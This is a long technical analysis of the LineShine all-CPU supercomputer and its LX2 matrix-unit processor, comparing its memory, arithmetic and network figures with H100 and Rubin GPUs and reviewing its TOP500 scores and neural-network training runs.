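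Intel also sold the Xeon Max, a version of Sapphire Rapids that has both matrix units and stacked memory, with 64 GB of HBM. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues, 2023) grouped such Xeons with Fugaku's processors as "converged" designs. Sapphire Rapids was still far behind the GPUs of its time, with a measured 20 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 850 GB/s from its HBM, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100.

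Arm, which designs the instruction set that most phones use, has its own matrix extension, called SME. Apple's M4 and the LX2 both have SME units. In October 2025, Intel and AMD announced a shared matrix extension, ACE, which should let the same matrix code run on both companies' CPUs. An extension defines only the instructions a program can use, so the speed depends on how many multipliers the chip's designers build to carry them out.

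In *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, Morgan (2026) suggests thinking of the LX2 and recent Xeons as a kind of CPU-GPU hybrid without the graphics. A "CPU-only" supercomputer can therefore do most of its arithmetic in circuits that resemble a GPU's tensor cores.

### How an LX2 core multiplies matrices

The LX2 has 304 Armv9 cores on two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon in one package. Each core has a vector unit and an SME matrix unit. The matrix unit works with outer products, in which every number in one list multiplies every number in another. Two 2 × 2 matrices show how this adds up to an ordinary matrix product. Suppose the rows of the first are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of the second are (5, 6) and (7, 8):

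1. The unit takes the first column of the first matrix, (1, 3), and the first row of the second, (5, 6). Their outer product has the rows (5, 6) and (15, 18), and the unit stores these four numbers as running totals.
2. It takes the second column, (2, 4), and the second row, (7, 8). Their outer product has the rows (14, 16) and (28, 32).
3. It adds these to the running totals, which gives (19, 22) and (43, 50), the correct result.

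The LX2's registers are 512 bits wide and hold eight FP64 numbers, so each instruction multiplies eight numbers by eight others and updates an 8 × 8 block of totals. That is 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP. In his *ISC'26 recap*, Lockwood (2026) shows that one such instruction per cycle in each core accounts exactly for the official peak speed:

304 cores × 128 FLOP × 1.55 billion cycles per second = 60.3 TFLOP/s

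An A64FX core, with two vector units of the same width, does 32 FLOP per cycle in FP64.

The same registers hold sixteen FP32 numbers, so an FP32 outer product has 256 multiply-adds, four times as many as in FP64. But Dongarra gives the LX2's FP32 peak as 120.6 TFLOP/s, only twice the FP64 figure, so the core apparently needs two cycles for each of these instructions. The BF16 peak of about 240 TFLOP/s also works out to one instruction every two cycles, or 512 FLOP per cycle, half the rate of an Intel core with AMX. INT8 seems to run at full speed, with 960 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Even if BF16 ran at full speed, the LX2 would reach only about 480 TFLOP/s, half of an H100's peak.

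Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who works for a company that sells AI technology, notes that many GPU threads cooperate on each matrix product, whereas each LX2 core fills its own block of totals and can run a different program from its neighbours. He expects the LX2's design to help with small or oddly shaped matrices, but guesses that it takes more chip area and energy per operation than tensor cores do.

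CPU matrix units also depend on the vector units beside them. *Matrix-PIC* (Rao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that matrix units can't gather data from scattered positions or scatter results back. Programs therefore use the vector unit to collect the data and handle branches, and the matrix unit for the dense arithmetic in between.

Rao and colleagues used this division of labour for a plasma simulation on the LX2. The program follows charged particles through a grid, and each particle adds to the electric current at the grid points around it. When several particles update the same point, their writes can collide. The researchers kept the particles sorted by grid cell so that the matrix unit could add up the contributions of many neighbouring particles before writing to the grid. In the most demanding version of this step, their program was 8.7 times as fast as the original and twice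 as fast as their best version for the vector unit. The speedup for whole simulations was smaller, between 1.19 and 2.63 times.

They also report that the program reached 83 percent of the LX2's theoretical peak, almost 2.8 times the share that a well-tuned CUDA program reached on a data-center GPU. This is good evidence that a CPU matrix unit can do irregular work. It doesn't show that the LX2 was faster than the GPU, because each percentage is a share of that chip's own peak. Yutong Lu, one of the paper's authors, is also LineShine's chief designer.

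### Why the HBM is fast only for nearby cores

The LX2's cores form eight clusters of 38, and the cores in each cluster share a 28.5 MB cache. Each cluster also has its own 4 GB of HBM and 32 GB of DDR, according to ServeTheHome's *Arm CPUs Take Number 1 in Latest Top500 List with Chinese LineShine*, which gives each processor 32 GB of HBM and 256 GB of DDR. Some accounts give twice these totals, which are the figures for a node with two processors.

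Lockwood lists a measured bandwidth of 450 GB/s for each HBM stack, or 3.6 TB/s for all eight, compared with a theoretical 4 TB/s. The processor reaches that total only when all eight clusters read from their own stacks at the same time. If a program put all its data in one stack, the whole chip would share 450 GB/s, less than an ordinary AMD EPYC 9005 server CPU gets from DDR. Data from another cluster's stack must also cross the chip's internal links, which adds delay.

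Splitting a language model across the clusters works around this fairly well. In BF16, Llama-3.1-8B takes up 16 GB, or 2 GB per stack. Each cluster can hold an eighth of every weight matrix, multiply the inputs by its own part and pass its share of the outputs to the other clusters. A layer's full output for one token is only 8 KB. With the weights split this way, the LX2 could generate at most 250 tokens per second for one user, compared with 209 for the H100 and 1,200 for a Rubin GPU.

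A larger model, with 70 GB of weights, would fill the LX2's HBM and leave 38 GB in DDR. The DDR has a measured bandwidth of 125 GB/s per die, or 250 GB/s in total, so reading those 38 GB would take 152 milliseconds for every token. The LX2 could therefore generate fewer than 7 tokens per second, compared with 9 on the EPYC 9005 and 48 on an H100. Keeping the whole model in HBM would require at least three LX2s.

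The LX2 can also use its HBM as a large cache for the DDR, with dedicated circuits that copy data between the two. Lockwood says an older Intel chip, Knights Landing, had a similar mode, which gave programmers most of the benefit of its fast memory with little effort. This mode wouldn't help much with a 70 GB dense model, because the model runs through all its weights before it needs the first one again. By then, it would have pushed many of those weights out of the 32 GB cache.

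DDR's lower speed matters less with large batches. Once a BF16 program uses each weight for about 1,000 tokens, the LX2's arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights from DDR. Training and long prompts can easily involve that many tokens, so much of the model could stay in DDR.

### The LX2 beside an H100 and a Rubin

Lockwood compares the LX2 with an H100 line by line. The table adds Rubin, NVIDIA's current GPU. Speeds are peak values for the matrix units without sparsity, and Rubin's power is the figure NVIDIA assumes in some of its comparisons.

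| | LX2 CPU | H100 GPU | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| FP64 (TFLOP/s) | 60.3 | 67 | 33 |
| BF16 (TFLOP/s) | 240 | 989 | 4,000 |
| FP8 (TFLOP/s) | none | 1,979 | 17,500 |
| FP4 (TFLOP/s) | none | none | 35,000 |
| INT8 (TOPS) | 960 | 1,979 | 250 |
| Power | 690 W | 700 W | 1,800 W |
| BF16 TFLOP/s per watt | 0.35 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
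| Ridge point in BF16 (FLOP per byte) | 60 | 295 | 208 |

In FP64, the LX2 reaches 90 percent of the H100's speed at about the same power. Its manufacturing technology is probably older, since Lockwood puts Chinese chipmaking a few years behind the leaders, but LineShine's builders haven't disclosed who made the chip or how. So 304 independent cores, each with its own control logic, don't seem to slow a chip much if it has enough matrix circuitry. The H100's fourfold lead in BF16 comes largely from how the designers divided that circuitry between formats. The H100 is almost 15 times as fast in BF16 as in FP64, while the ratio for the LX2 is only four.

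Lockwood lists FP32 speeds of 120 TFLOP/s for the LX2 and 495 for the H100, but the H100's figure is for TF32, a shortened format that keeps only 10 of FP32's 23 fraction bits. In full FP32, the H100 does 67 TFLOP/s, so the LX2 is faster.

Rubin has about half the LX2's native FP64 speed. For dense matrix products, however, NVIDIA lists 200 TFLOP/s when Rubin emulates FP64 with lower-precision numbers, and Matsuoka thinks better software might roughly double that. Emulation works less well for sparse and irregular calculations, so the LX2's native FP64 circuits are more useful for those.

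For language models, the LX2's lack of FP8 and FP4 circuits matters more. It has to convert weights in those formats to BF16 before multiplying, so in FP8 an H100 has 8 times the LX2's peak speed and a Rubin has 73 times. Converting the model to INT8 for the LX2 would narrow those gaps to 2 times and 18 times, if the model stayed accurate enough. The LX2 is almost four times as fast as Rubin in INT8 because NVIDIA has cut Rubin's support for that format, but Rubin's owners would use FP8 or FP4 instead.

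The LX2 compares best with the H100 on small batches because its ridge point is low. With BF16 weights in HBM, its maximum speed is higher than the H100's up to about 72 tokens per batch. Beyond that, the LX2 is already at its arithmetic limit, while the H100 keeps speeding up to nearly 300 tokens, where it is four times as fast. Lockwood notes that the 578 tokens per second Chinese media cite for AI on LineShine covers only decode, which depends mostly on HBM bandwidth.

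### "Do We Still Need GPUs?"

LineShine's success led three prominent supercomputing researchers to ask whether science and AI still need GPUs. TOP500 co-founder Jack Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zurich and Satoshi Matsuoka published "Do We Still Need GPUs?" in June 2026. Matsuoka lists a longer July edition with evidence from Fugaku and the LX2.

According to Lockwood, the article argues from rough calculations, made with help from the AI model Claude, that Arm CPUs with matrix extensions could compete with GPUs on sparse models that already run inefficiently on GPUs. He finds the title misleading because this claim is much narrower than saying that GPUs have become unnecessary.

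Matsuoka used to be more sceptical of matrix units. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020), which he co-wrote, found little reason for supercomputers to adopt more of them. Scientific programs spent so little time on dense matrix products that the units would have let existing supercomputers do only about 10% more work. He and his co-authors also expected tensor cores to reach diminishing returns in deep learning soon, which didn't happen. Work like Rao and colleagues' plasma program weakens the argument about scientific programs by showing that programmers can turn some other calculations into matrix products.

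Sparsity could favour the LX2 in mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so in a batch of 1,000 tokens each expert processes an average of 31. With 16-bit weights, the chip performs about 31 FLOP for every byte it reads, well below the ridge point of all three chips in the table. Memory bandwidth therefore limits throughput to about 125 TFLOP/s on the LX2 and 105 on the H100. The H100's extra arithmetic capacity would go unused, and the CPU would be slightly faster.

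But the same calculation gives Rubin about 600 TFLOP/s, because it has almost five times the LX2's bandwidth. The argument therefore works against the H100, a GPU from 2022, but not against current GPUs. The LX2 also has less HBM. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek V3 would fill the HBM of 21 LX2s, compared with nine H100s or three Rubins. A provider with enough users could also enlarge the batch to make use of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity.

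Models with irregular sparsity might suit CPUs better. Lockwood doesn't discuss that case in detail, but he argues that, in general, AI developers adapt their methods to widely available hardware faster than companies can design chips. Intel took seven quarters from announcing its CPU with HBM to delivering it to the first customers. In the seven quarters after ChatGPT's release, developers came up with speculative decoding, paged storage for keys and values, faster attention computation, and ways to run prefill and decode on separate machines. As long as most developers have GPUs, they have good reason to choose models that run well on them.

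Nobody else can easily switch to the LX2 either. Lockwood sees no sign that it will become a commercial product whose sales could pay for a successor. He thinks the market for FP64 chips is too small for a company like Intel or NVIDIA to keep developing them. China's supercomputing centers face a different choice because US export restrictions prevent them from buying American chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Lockwood calls China's leading AI accelerator, also lacks FP8 matrix circuits.

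### Software

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calls the maturity of NVIDIA's CUDA software the GPU's decisive advantage, because its libraries and compilers make models easier to deploy and other chips harder to switch to. An Arm CPU can run a lot of existing software, and LineShine supports PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks. GPU programs can calculate and exchange data at the same time by placing work in queues called streams. But PyTorch has no equivalent of streams on CPUs, so LineShine's engineers added one, as Lockwood reports.

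Dongarra reports large gains from new software for the LX2. Matrix products ran 1.11 to 1.75 times as fast as with the manufacturer's library, and attention ran 13.6 times as fast on average as with the best earlier methods. These gains also show that the earlier software was less mature than GPU libraries, which already run close to the hardware's limit. Dongarra also says that workloads such as attention and grid simulations can use more than 40 percent of the matrix units' peak, which in some cases leaves more than half unused.

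CPU-only machines simplify some programs, partly because programmers don't have to copy data between a CPU and a separate GPU. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* mentions their larger shared pools of memory and suitability for scientific AI programs with irregular control flow.

For scientific software, the choice between CPUs and GPUs may matter less than it used to. Sun's physics program uses the same source code on CPUs and on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, and he reports that on an A100 it is competitive with a program written directly in CUDA. He also ran it on up to 512 LineShine nodes. The physics part needed no separate versions, but he had to add special routines for the CPUs' vector units.

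### Energy

A CPU with matrix units needs only a little more energy than a GPU for FP64 work. According to ServeTheHome, LineShine does about 52 billion FLOP/s per watt on the TOP500 benchmark. El Capitan, which uses AMD's combined CPU-GPU chips, does about 60 billion.

The gap is much larger for AI. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is smaller than those of the largest models, would use about 20 gigawatt-hours on LX2s, about 5 on H100s and about 3 on Rubins, if every chip ran in BF16 at 40 percent of its peak. If most of the run could use FP8, Rubins would need less than 1 gigawatt-hour. These figures leave out cooling, networks and the CPUs that accompany the GPUs. Even so, GPUs would do several times as much training with the same amount of electricity.

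### Links between processors

Each LineShine node has a network connection of 1.6 terabits per second for its two LX2 processors, or 100 GB/s each. Singh, in *China's exascale bet against GPUs*, gives about 3.6 TB/s, 36 times as much, for the link between an AMD MI455X and the other GPUs in its rack. The ratio would be 18 if AMD's figure combines both directions, as chip makers' figures often do.

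Singh argues that calling LineShine's network slow misses the point, because each node is powerful enough to work more independently and doesn't need to exchange intermediate results with other chips every few milliseconds. That is true of many simulations, in which each node handles one region and exchanges data only with its neighbours. The argument is less convincing for large language models. A model that doesn't fit in 32 GB of HBM needs several LX2s to run fast, and they have to exchange results in every layer.

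The LX2's link isn't especially slow relative to its arithmetic speed, though. The LX2 can do 2,400 BF16 FLOP for every byte it can send, and the MI455X about 1,400, or 2,800 if its link figure covers both directions, so the network should slow large matrix products about as much on either chip. The LX2 is at a bigger disadvantage when it generates text with a mixture-of-experts model, which has to send tokens to experts on other chips in every layer. It can read 40 bytes from HBM for each byte it can send, compared with 6 to 13 for the MI455X, so the LX2's link is more likely to keep it from using its full memory bandwidth.

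The fast GPU links only connect GPUs within a rack or similar group. Between servers, an H100 typically has a 50 GB/s connection, half the bandwidth of an LX2's. But LineShine's network also has less bandwidth between groups of 128 nodes than within them. Lockwood's reconstruction of its layout implies that if all the processors sent data to distant parts of the machine at once, each would get only about an eighth of its 100 GB/s. He considers that enough for the TOP500 benchmark. Training a large model across the whole machine would require software that keeps most of the traffic within each group.

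## What CPU-only supercomputers score and what they have trained

LineShine ranks first in the world on two of the main supercomputer benchmarks and fourth on the one that most resembles training a neural network. Researchers have trained neural networks on it and on older machines without GPUs, but those runs reached a much smaller share of the hardware's peak speed than the best GPU runs.

### HPL, HPL-MxP and HPCG

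The TOP500 list ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves N equations with N unknowns in FP64. The equations are dense, meaning that every unknown appears in every equation. HPL uses the elimination method that students learn in school, in which one equation serves to remove an unknown from all the equations below it. For efficiency, it handles a few hundred unknowns at a time:

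1. The processors that hold the next few hundred columns of the matrix eliminate the unknowns in those columns. They swap rows where necessary to avoid dividing by very small numbers.
2. They send the results to the other processors.
3. All the processors update the rest of the matrix, which takes one large matrix multiplication.

*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as about ⅔N³ FLOP. A machine's score is that total divided by its running time. Nearly all the arithmetic happens in step 3, so HPL mainly measures how fast a machine multiplies FP64 matrices.

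Dongarra reports that LineShine solved a system with 37.6 million unknowns. By the formula, this took 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is four and a half hours of work at LineShine's speed of 2.198 exaflop/s (1 exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). The matrix took up 11.3 million GB, almost eight times the capacity of LineShine's HBM, so most of it must have been in the slower DDR. HPL can still run fast from DDR because the processors use each number many times after fetching it.

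HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem with the mixed-precision method described earlier. Its score uses HPL's operation count, so the two results are comparable. On Aurora, a GPU supercomputer in the United States, storing the matrix in BF16 left room for twice as many unknowns as in HPL, and so eight times as much arithmetic. Goto and colleagues' figures imply that Aurora still finished in about three hours, compared with more than four for HPL.

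HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) also solves equations in FP64, but its matrix is sparse. Each equation involves one point in a three-dimensional grid and its 26 nearest neighbours, so each row of the matrix has at most 27 nonzero entries. The program starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it, mostly by multiplying the matrix by a vector. Each entry takes about 12 bytes, 8 for its value and 4 for its position, and is used for only one multiplication and one addition. That is one sixth of a FLOP per byte, far below the LX2's FP64 ridge point of 15, so HPCG's speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth.

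The scores below come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). HPL and HPL-MxP scores are in exaflop/s, and HPCG scores are in petaflop/s (1 exaflop/s is 1,000 petaflop/s).

| Machine | Main processors | HPL | HPL-MxP | Gain from mixed precision | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | CPUs | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times | 22.00 |
| El Capitan | Combined CPU-GPU chips | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times | 17.41 |
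| Frontier | GPUs | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times | 14.05 |
| Aurora | GPUs | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times | 5.61 |

El Capitan is the most useful comparison because it has almost the same number of chips as LineShine, 45,000 AMD MI300As against 45,360 LX2s. Dongarra lists both machines with an official FP64 peak of about 2.7 exaflop/s. LineShine scores higher on HPL because it reached about 80 percent of that peak, while El Capitan reached 66 percent. LineShine also used more power, 42.2 megawatts against about 30.

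El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine on HPL-MxP. LineShine's LX2 processor is only four times as fast in 16-bit formats as in FP64, and LineShine's score is already 73 percent of its 16-bit peak, so better software couldn't raise it much. AMD rates El Capitan's MI300A at 981 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, four times the LX2's speed. El Capitan reached less than 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, so the gap between the two machines' scores is smaller than the gap between their peak speeds. The largest speedup from HPL to HPL-MxP on the list was 24.4 times, on SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses NVIDIA's B200 GPUs.

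LineShine and El Capitan have about the same memory bandwidth, measured at around 3.6 TB/s per chip, or roughly 160,000 TB/s per machine. That would support about 27 petaflop/s on HPCG. LineShine reached 81 percent of that and El Capitan about 65 percent. LineShine must have kept nearly all the data in HBM, since its DDR could support only about 2 petaflop/s.

Fugaku, the Japanese CPU-only machine from 2020, comes third on HPCG with 16.00 petaflop/s, although its HPL score is a fifth of LineShine's. Its 158,976 processors each have about 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so its total bandwidth is about the same as LineShine's. CPU-only machines can therefore compete with GPU supercomputers on HPCG, provided they have HBM.

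Training a neural network is closer to HPL-MxP than to HPL, because it consists mostly of dense matrix products in low-precision number formats. Generating text for one user is closer to HPCG. HPL, which decides the official ranking, is therefore a poor guide to performance on either task, though HPL-MxP and HPCG are not substitutes for timing a real model.

### LineShine measured in GPUs

LineShine's peak in BF16 is 45,360 × 240 TFLOP/s, or 10.9 exaflop/s. That equals about 11,000 H100s at 989 TFLOP/s each. Other measures, shown in the table, give very different numbers. All of them compare peak figures, and the FP8 row assumes that LineShine does the same work in BF16.

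| Measure | LineShine's total | Equivalent H100s | Equivalent Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM bandwidth | 181,000 TB/s | 54,000 | 9,450 |
| FP64 | 2.74 exaflop/s | 41,000 | 83,000 |
| HBM capacity | 1.45 million GB | 18,000 | 5,000 |
| BF16 | 10.9 exaflop/s | 11,000 | 2,700 |
| Work that GPUs can do in FP8 | 10.9 exaflop/s | 5,500 | 620 |

For BF16 training, 38 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks would match all of LineShine. If the GPUs could use FP8 throughout, nine racks would be enough.

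LineShine looks much larger on the TOP500 list. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, has 14,400 H100s and scores 561 petaflop/s on HPL, or 39 TFLOP/s per GPU. At that rate, matching LineShine's HPL score would take 56,000 H100s, five times as many as matching its BF16 peak. Estimates of a machine's value for AI based on its TOP500 score could easily be off by a factor of five.

The time LineShine would need to train a large model depends on its utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real program reaches. At 30 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 354 days, but 30 percent may be too optimistic. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 15.7 percent for a model trained in BF16 on 40,960 of LineShine's processors. At that level, the same run would take almost two years on the full machine and use nearly 700 gigawatt-hours of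 electricity, assuming the machine drew as much power as it does when running HPL.

### AI companies' clusters and training runs

Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power used for AI, estimated that the largest AI cluster in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with about 200,000 chips. If each chip were as fast as an H100, Colossus would have about 18 times LineShine's BF16 peak and could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 20 days at 30 percent utilisation. Epoch also found that the performance of leading clusters had been doubling every nine months. If that pace has continued, the largest cluster is now about five times as powerful as Colossus was then.

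The next table shows how long some well-known training runs would take on LineShine. Epoch estimated the training compute for GPT-4 and Grok 4. The figure for DeepSeek V3 is its 37 billion active parameters times its 14.8 trillion training tokens, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Training run | FLOP | Time at 30% utilisation | Time at 15.7% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 12 days | 22 days |
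| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 74 days | 142 days |
| Round number for comparison | 10²⁶ | 354 days | 1.9 years |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 years | 9.3 years |

In terms of arithmetic alone, LineShine could train a model like GPT-4 in a few months, but a model like Grok 4 would take many years. These estimates also assume that one project could use the whole machine without interruption, but LineShine belongs to a national research center and many groups share it.

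Most AI clusters never appear in the TOP500. Entry is voluntary, and owners have to run an FP64 benchmark that is irrelevant to AI and publish details of their machine. A machine needed 2.857 petaflop/s to get onto the November 2026 list, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026). At Eagle's speed per GPU, 73 H100s could reach that, yet only 291 of the 500 listed machines have any accelerators.

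The Russian magazine also cites Epoch AI's estimate that five American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Only one machine in the top ten, Eagle, belongs to a large cloud company. All 500 machines together score 19.57 exaflop/s, which about 500,000 H100s would match at Eagle's score per H100.

The TOP500 list also changes slowly. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), the November list had 27 new machines, the fewest ever, and LineShine kept first place with the same scores as in June.

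The ranking isn't complete for scientific supercomputers either. Morgan describes two Chinese machines that apparently passed 1 exaflop/s on HPL in 2021, before any American machine did, without China officially announcing them. OceanLight uses Sunway processors, and Tianhe-3 pairs Arm CPUs with separate accelerators. So a CPU-only machine could be in use for years before it appears in the ranking, if it ever does.

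### Training on Sunway and Fugaku

Researchers had already trained large neural networks on OceanLight. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machine has 102,400 processors, each with an FP16 peak of 55 TFLOP/s, for a total of 5.7 exaflop/s. Each Sunway processor combines six general-purpose cores with 384 much simpler ones that do most of the arithmetic, so it isn't quite an ordinary CPU.

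In 2022, a Chinese team presented BaGuaLu, a software system for training mixture-of-experts models on this machine. Using about 37 million cores and mixed precision, it trained a 14.5-trillion-parameter model at just over 1 exaflop/s, about 19 percent of those processors' FP16 peak. The team also showed that a 174-trillion-parameter model would fit on the machine, and compared that parameter count with the number of synapses in a human brain.

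Those parameter counts are far higher than those of most current language models, but BaGuaLu's achievement was running models that large. It tested speed and capacity, and didn't produce a finished model that could compete with leading systems. Parameter counts are especially misleading for mixture-of-experts models, because adding experts takes more memory but hardly any more arithmetic per token.

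A group of Japanese universities, companies and the RIKEN research institute released the language model Fugaku-LLM in 2024. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 of Fugaku's processors. By the usual formula, this took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than LineShine's four-and-a-half-hour HPL run. A thousand H100s at 40 percent utilisation could do as much arithmetic in 21 hours. The project showed that a supercomputer with no GPUs and no matrix units can train a useful language model, but GPT-4's training took about 700 times as much computation.

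### A BF16 training run on LineShine

Zhang and colleagues' model, D2AR, compresses satellite images by a factor of up to 10,000. Satellites photograph the same planet again and again, so the model can learn from old images what each kind of place looks like and use that to fill in details missing from the compressed version.

D2AR is a dense transformer with 6.3 billion parameters. Training in BF16 sustained 1.54 exaflop/s and peaked at 2.16, including the time for reading and writing data. The sustained speed was only 15.7 percent of the hardware's peak, and Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for this. Each cluster of cores has little memory nearby, so the software had to spread the weights, gradients and other training data over many clusters. HBM bandwidth also fell with distance, from 450 GB/s for a cluster's own stack to 230 for another stack on the same die, 170 for the other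 die and only 45 for the other processor in the node.

Software was another problem. Common AI frameworks take a fixed amount of time to start each operation, manage its data and synchronise the processors. Zhang and colleagues explain that a GPU usually has enough work per operation to hide this overhead, but on the LX2 it took up a noticeable part of the time. The libraries that exchange data between processors were also poorly suited to training on CPUs, particularly in BF16.

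The table compares this run with others that Zhang and colleagues list. ByteDance's MegaScale trained a language model on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which came out in 2020, and AxoNN trained one on H100s. ORBIT-2 trained a climate model on the AMD GPUs in Frontier. The remaining row describes a small cosmology model trained on Fugaku's A64FX processors, the only earlier CPU training run on their list.

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Sustained speed (petaflop/s) | Utilisation | TFLOP/s per chip |
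|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2AR | 6.3 billion | 40,960 LX2 CPUs | 1,543 | 15.7% | 38 |
| Cosmology model | 7 million | 16,384 A64FX CPUs | 2.2 | 2% | 0.14 |
| MegaScale | 175 billion | 12,288 A100 GPUs | 2,166 | 55% | 176 |
| AxoNN | 60 billion | 6,144 H100 GPUs | 1,423 | 23% | 232 |
| ORBIT-2 | 10 billion | 65,536 MI250X GPUs | 4,100 | about 16% | 63 |

MegaScale was 40 percent faster than D2AR with fewer than a third as many chips, all of a much older design. But GPU systems can have low utilisation too. ORBIT-2 and AxoNN ran on GPUs, and their utilisation was little or no higher than D2AR's. Scientific models and very large numbers of chips make high utilisation harder to reach, so LineShine might do better with a conventional language model and a few years of software work.

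On the other hand, D2AR used batches of 252 million tokens, 20 times as large as MegaScale's. The processors combine their weight updates after every batch, so larger batches mean less communication for the same amount of arithmetic. Language-model developers can't enlarge their batches indefinitely, because beyond some point the extra tokens in each batch add little to what the model learns. With smaller batches, LineShine's network would probably slow training more.

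GPU supercomputers are already training language models. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports training such models on trillions of tokens on Aurora. The largest model had 220 billion parameters and ran on up to 12,288 GPU tiles, or 6,144 GPUs. Each tile kept about 90 percent of its speed when the number of tiles rose from 384 to 12,288. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) lists uses for LineShine such as scientific AI and running large models, but not training language models.

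### MatRIS-MoE

LineShine compares best with accelerators on a model that needs more precise numbers. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of this model, MatRIS-MoE, which predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. Calculating these from quantum mechanics is very slow, but a neural network that imitates the calculations can simulate materials and molecules much faster.

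The researchers tested their model on LineShine and on CNIS, another Chinese supercomputer, which has 45,056 GPU-like accelerators. CNIS isn't in the TOP500's top ten, although its FP64 peak of 1.47 exaflop/s suggests it belongs there.

| MatRIS-MoE with 11.5 billion parameters, FP32 | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Processors used | 40,960 LX2 CPUs | 45,056 accelerators |
| FP32 peak per processor | 121 TFLOP/s | 65.5 TFLOP/s |
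| 16-bit peak per processor | 241 TFLOP/s | 470 TFLOP/s |
| Speed during training | 1.20 exaflop/s | 1.05 exaflop/s |
| Share of FP32 peak | 24.4% | 35.5% |
| Speed including start-up | 1.03 exaflop/s | 0.76 exaflop/s |

The CPU machine was 14 percent faster during training. Its lead was larger when start-up time was included, but the test ran for only 1,000 training steps, and start-up would matter little in a run lasting weeks.

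MatRIS-MoE needs FP32 because small errors in the forces can make a simulation unstable. The model predicts the force on an atom by calculating how the energy would change if the atom moved. Training then requires calculating how the error in that force would change with each weight, which means taking the derivative of a derivative. Zhou and colleagues say this doubles the computation and memory needed, and that the model has to use FP32 throughout, whereas language models can use FP16 or FP8.

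This requirement removes the accelerators' main advantage. CNIS's chips are seven times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, while the LX2 is only twice as fast. In FP32, LineShine's processors had 1.7 times the combined peak of CNIS's, and LineShine won despite its lower utilisation. In FP16, CNIS would have 2.1 times LineShine's peak. If each machine kept its FP32 utilisation, which is unlikely to be exactly true, CNIS would train a 16-bit model about three times as fast as LineShine. CNIS's accelerators are also far from the best available, with half an H100's 16-bit speed and 1.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The result is good evidence that CPUs with matrix units can train some scientific models, but weak evidence about language models.

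LineShine also needed more software work. In tests on an eighth of each machine, better software cut the time per training step from 40.7 to 8.1 seconds on LineShine and from 7.7 to 2.7 seconds on CNIS. In each cluster of 38 LX2 cores, the team used 32 for the model's calculations, five for communication and one for the operating system. They also wrote code to move data into HBM before each large operation, because PyTorch's standard operations made poor use of that memory.

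Zhou and colleagues used the 11.5-billion-parameter model only for these speed tests and fully trained a smaller version, with 1.09 billion parameters, instead. On many of the team's tests, the smaller version matched or nearly matched the accuracy of the leading models in its field.

The large version also might not learn well at full speed. In a trial on 1 percent of the data, raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 increased the final error in energy predictions by almost 10 percent, and the full LineShine run used batches of about 15,000. Adding processors shortens training much less if the batch can't grow too. When the researchers spread a fixed total batch over eight times as many processors, LineShine ran only about four times as fast, and CNIS did little better.

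### A simulation with as many neurons as a human brain

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used LineShine to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. The simulation wasn't a training run, and its neurons work differently from those in a language model. Each has a voltage that rises or falls with incoming signals and gradually leaks away. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a brief spike to the neurons it connects to.

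The researchers used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each of about 20,000 small regions and how densely to connect the regions. Scans don't show individual synapses, so the software generated those at random, along with their strengths and delays.

The main simulation took about 2,900 seconds on 36,864 processors and ran at 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1 percent of the processors' FP64 peak. Feng and colleagues don't say how many seconds of brain activity it simulated, so we can't tell how much slower it ran than a real brain.

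The low share of peak is normal for this kind of work, which spends most of its time fetching scattered data and sending small messages. The messages averaged 357 bytes, while the network runs efficiently only with messages of several thousand bytes. Signals in the brain take time to arrive, so a spike had an average of 76 simulation steps to reach its target, and the software used that time to bundle it with others. This made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software.

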